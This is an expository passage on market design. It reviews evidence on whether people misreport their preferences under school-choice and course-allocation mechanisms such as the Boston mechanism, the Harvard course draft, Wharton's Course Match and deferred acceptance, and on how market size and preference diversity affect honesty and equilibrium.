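Under Boston's former school choice mechanism and the Harvard Business School course draft, even participants who cannot affect the market as a whole may gain by misreporting their preferences. Evidence from both shows that many people do misreport, though often badly.

Azevedo and Budish's evidence on Boston comes from a 2006 study by Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and co-authors. Some parents ranked a relatively unpopular school high on their list to secure a seat there. Others filled the top of their list with popular schools that were out of reach, and in extreme cases their children got into none of the schools they had listed.

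Researchers cannot prove from the submitted lists alone that a particular family lied, because a family that ranks an unpopular school first may really prefer it. Mistakes are easier to detect. A school that fills up in the first round has no seats left for students who ranked it second, so ranking it second wastes a place on the list whatever the family's preferences.

The evidence from Harvard is more direct. In *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (2012), Budish and Cantillon study the course draft using data on students' submitted and true preferences. The data confirmed their prediction in *Strategic Behavior in Multi-unit Assignment Problems* that students would overstate how much they wanted popular courses and so make those courses more crowded.

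The misreporting left students worse off than if everyone had been honest. They were also worse off than if everyone had misreported optimally, because some students misreported badly. But they still did better than under the usual strategy-proof alternative, in which students take turns in random order and each picks a whole schedule at once. Under that alternative, a student near the front of the queue fills her last places with courses she barely wants before the students behind her get their favourites, whereas in the draft everyone picks a first course before anyone picks a second.

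For the bidding points auction, Azevedo and Budish cite field and laboratory evidence that students misreport and that this lowers welfare. Some students get none of the courses they bid for.

Azevedo and Budish argue from cases like these that whether a mechanism is SP-L predicts serious misreporting better than whether it is exactly strategy-proof. All the mechanisms they know of with documented problems in large markets fail SP-L, but the mechanisms also differ in other ways. For example, many failed labour-market clearinghouses used priority matching, in which a hospital and a doctor who rank each other highly are matched first. Roth attributes the failures to unstable matchings, and Azevedo and Budish point out that priority matching is not SP-L either. Deferred acceptance is both stable and SP-L, so its success is consistent with both explanations.

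### Course Match at Wharton

In 2013 the Wharton School replaced a course-allocation mechanism that was not SP-L with Course Match, a version of Budish's approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. In several training slides, the school advised students not to think strategically, since each was "only one of 1600 students" and could not influence the prices. It told them to take the prices as given and report their true preferences, so that Course Match could buy them the best schedule within their budgets.

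According to Azevedo and Budish, better incentives played a key role in Wharton's decision to adopt Course Match and in its success during its first two years. They base this on student surveys and on reports from administrators, who valued truthful information about what students wanted. The administrators had worried about how easy the old mechanism was to manipulate, but they were not concerned that Course Match was only SP-L and not exactly strategy-proof.

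Favourable opinions do not show how many students reported honestly. Wharton told students to be honest at the same time as it changed its whole method of allocating courses, so we cannot isolate the effect of market size from its experience. Budish also designed the mechanism that he and Azevedo assess.

### More students per match

Laboratory experiments can vary the number of participants while keeping the rules the same. Yan Chen and co-authors (2018) do this for deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism in *Matching in the Large*. When they increased the number of students per match from 4 to 40, students told the truth more often under deferred acceptance and less often under the Boston mechanism.

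A shrinking gain from lying cannot explain the first of these changes, because under deferred acceptance students cannot gain by lying in a market of any size.

Chen and her co-authors then raised the number of participants to 4,000 by adding robots. When the robots always told the truth, market size did not affect how often people chose their best reply. When the robots imitated human behaviour, people chose their best reply more often in the larger market under both mechanisms, probably because they could predict others' behaviour more accurately. Better predictions encourage students to be honest under deferred acceptance, but they can also help a student find a profitable lie under the Boston mechanism.

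Efficiency fell under both mechanisms when the number of students rose from 4 to 40, so more honest reporting did not make the outcome more efficient. Deferred acceptance remained much more stable than the other mechanism.

The experiment leaves out the case that most of the theory is about, in which participants gain from lying in a small market but gain hardly anything in a large one. A similar experiment with Probabilistic Serial or a uniform-price auction would test the theory more directly.

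### Misreporting where honesty is best

People also misreport when they have nothing to gain. Azevedo and Budish cite a survey by Alex Rees-Jones which found that some doctors in the US residency match had not ranked hospitals honestly. Roth and Peranson had calculated that hardly any applicant could gain by lying in that match. Rees-Jones attributes the misreporting partly to doctors misunderstanding the system.

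Some of these lies may be harmless. A doctor loses nothing by leaving a famous hospital off her list if it would never have accepted her. But if she is wrong about her chances, she may miss a position she would have liked better. Such a survey also relies on doctors to report their preferences and lists accurately.

Participants in laboratory experiments still respond to incentives. Featherstone and Niederle (2016) note that many experiments have found students misreporting their preferences under the Boston mechanism. Azevedo and Budish report that misreporting is significantly less common in strategy-proof mechanisms than in easily manipulable ones, and less common still when participants can easily see why honesty is best.

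A mechanism can, however, encourage honesty without being strategy-proof. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2022) compares deferred acceptance with a variant that lets students agree to waive certain priorities. Waiving them doesn't change a student's own placement but can let other students into schools they prefer. Participants told the truth more often under this variant than under deferred acceptance, even though the variant is not strategy-proof.

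### Diverse preferences and smooth demand

The studies so far do not vary how diverse participants' preferences are, although many of the theorems rely on that diversity for continuity. *Aggregation and convergence in experimental general equilibrium economies* (Crockett, Friedman and Oprea, 2017) comes closer to testing the effect of diversity. Most market experiments assign preferences by paying participants according to a formula, but this one uses participants' own attitudes to risk.

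In their experiment, each person starts with 100 units of security x or 76 units of security y. A computer then picks one of two equally likely states. Security x pays only in one state and y only in the other, so owning some of each provides insurance. Before learning the state, people choose how much to exchange at many prices. Adding up the choices of any group gives its excess demand, without assuming anything about the form of its members' preferences.

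Crockett and colleagues use these choices to simulate thousands of economies. When they pair one owner of x with one owner of y, about 40 per cent of the economies have no equilibrium, several equilibria or an unstable one. In economies of 12 different people, the figure is 15 per cent. The economy of all the participants has a single, stable equilibrium.

Crockett and colleagues attribute this improvement to the differences between people's preferences. Market size alone does not explain it, since adding copies of the same pair of traders would leave excess demand per trader unchanged.

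An equilibrium can be fragile even when it is the only one. People faced each price twice and did not always make the same choice, so Crockett and colleagues could measure how much their demand varied. They call an equilibrium fragile if excess demand is so flat around it that this variation could shift the price substantially. The equilibrium is fragile in 70 per cent of pairs, 40 per cent of economies with 12 people and 12 per cent of those with 60. Having more people helps here, as well as having more diverse people, because random variations in different people's choices tend to cancel out.

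In the second part of the experiment, groups of 12 traded with each other while the price adjusted to balance supply and demand. Prices almost always converged to the predicted equilibrium when it was robust, but less often when it was fragile.

The predictions came from choices at fixed prices, where nobody could gain by misreporting. The experiment is therefore evidence that diverse preferences smooth honest demand, at least for trade in two risky securities, but it does not measure how often people would lie if they could influence the price.
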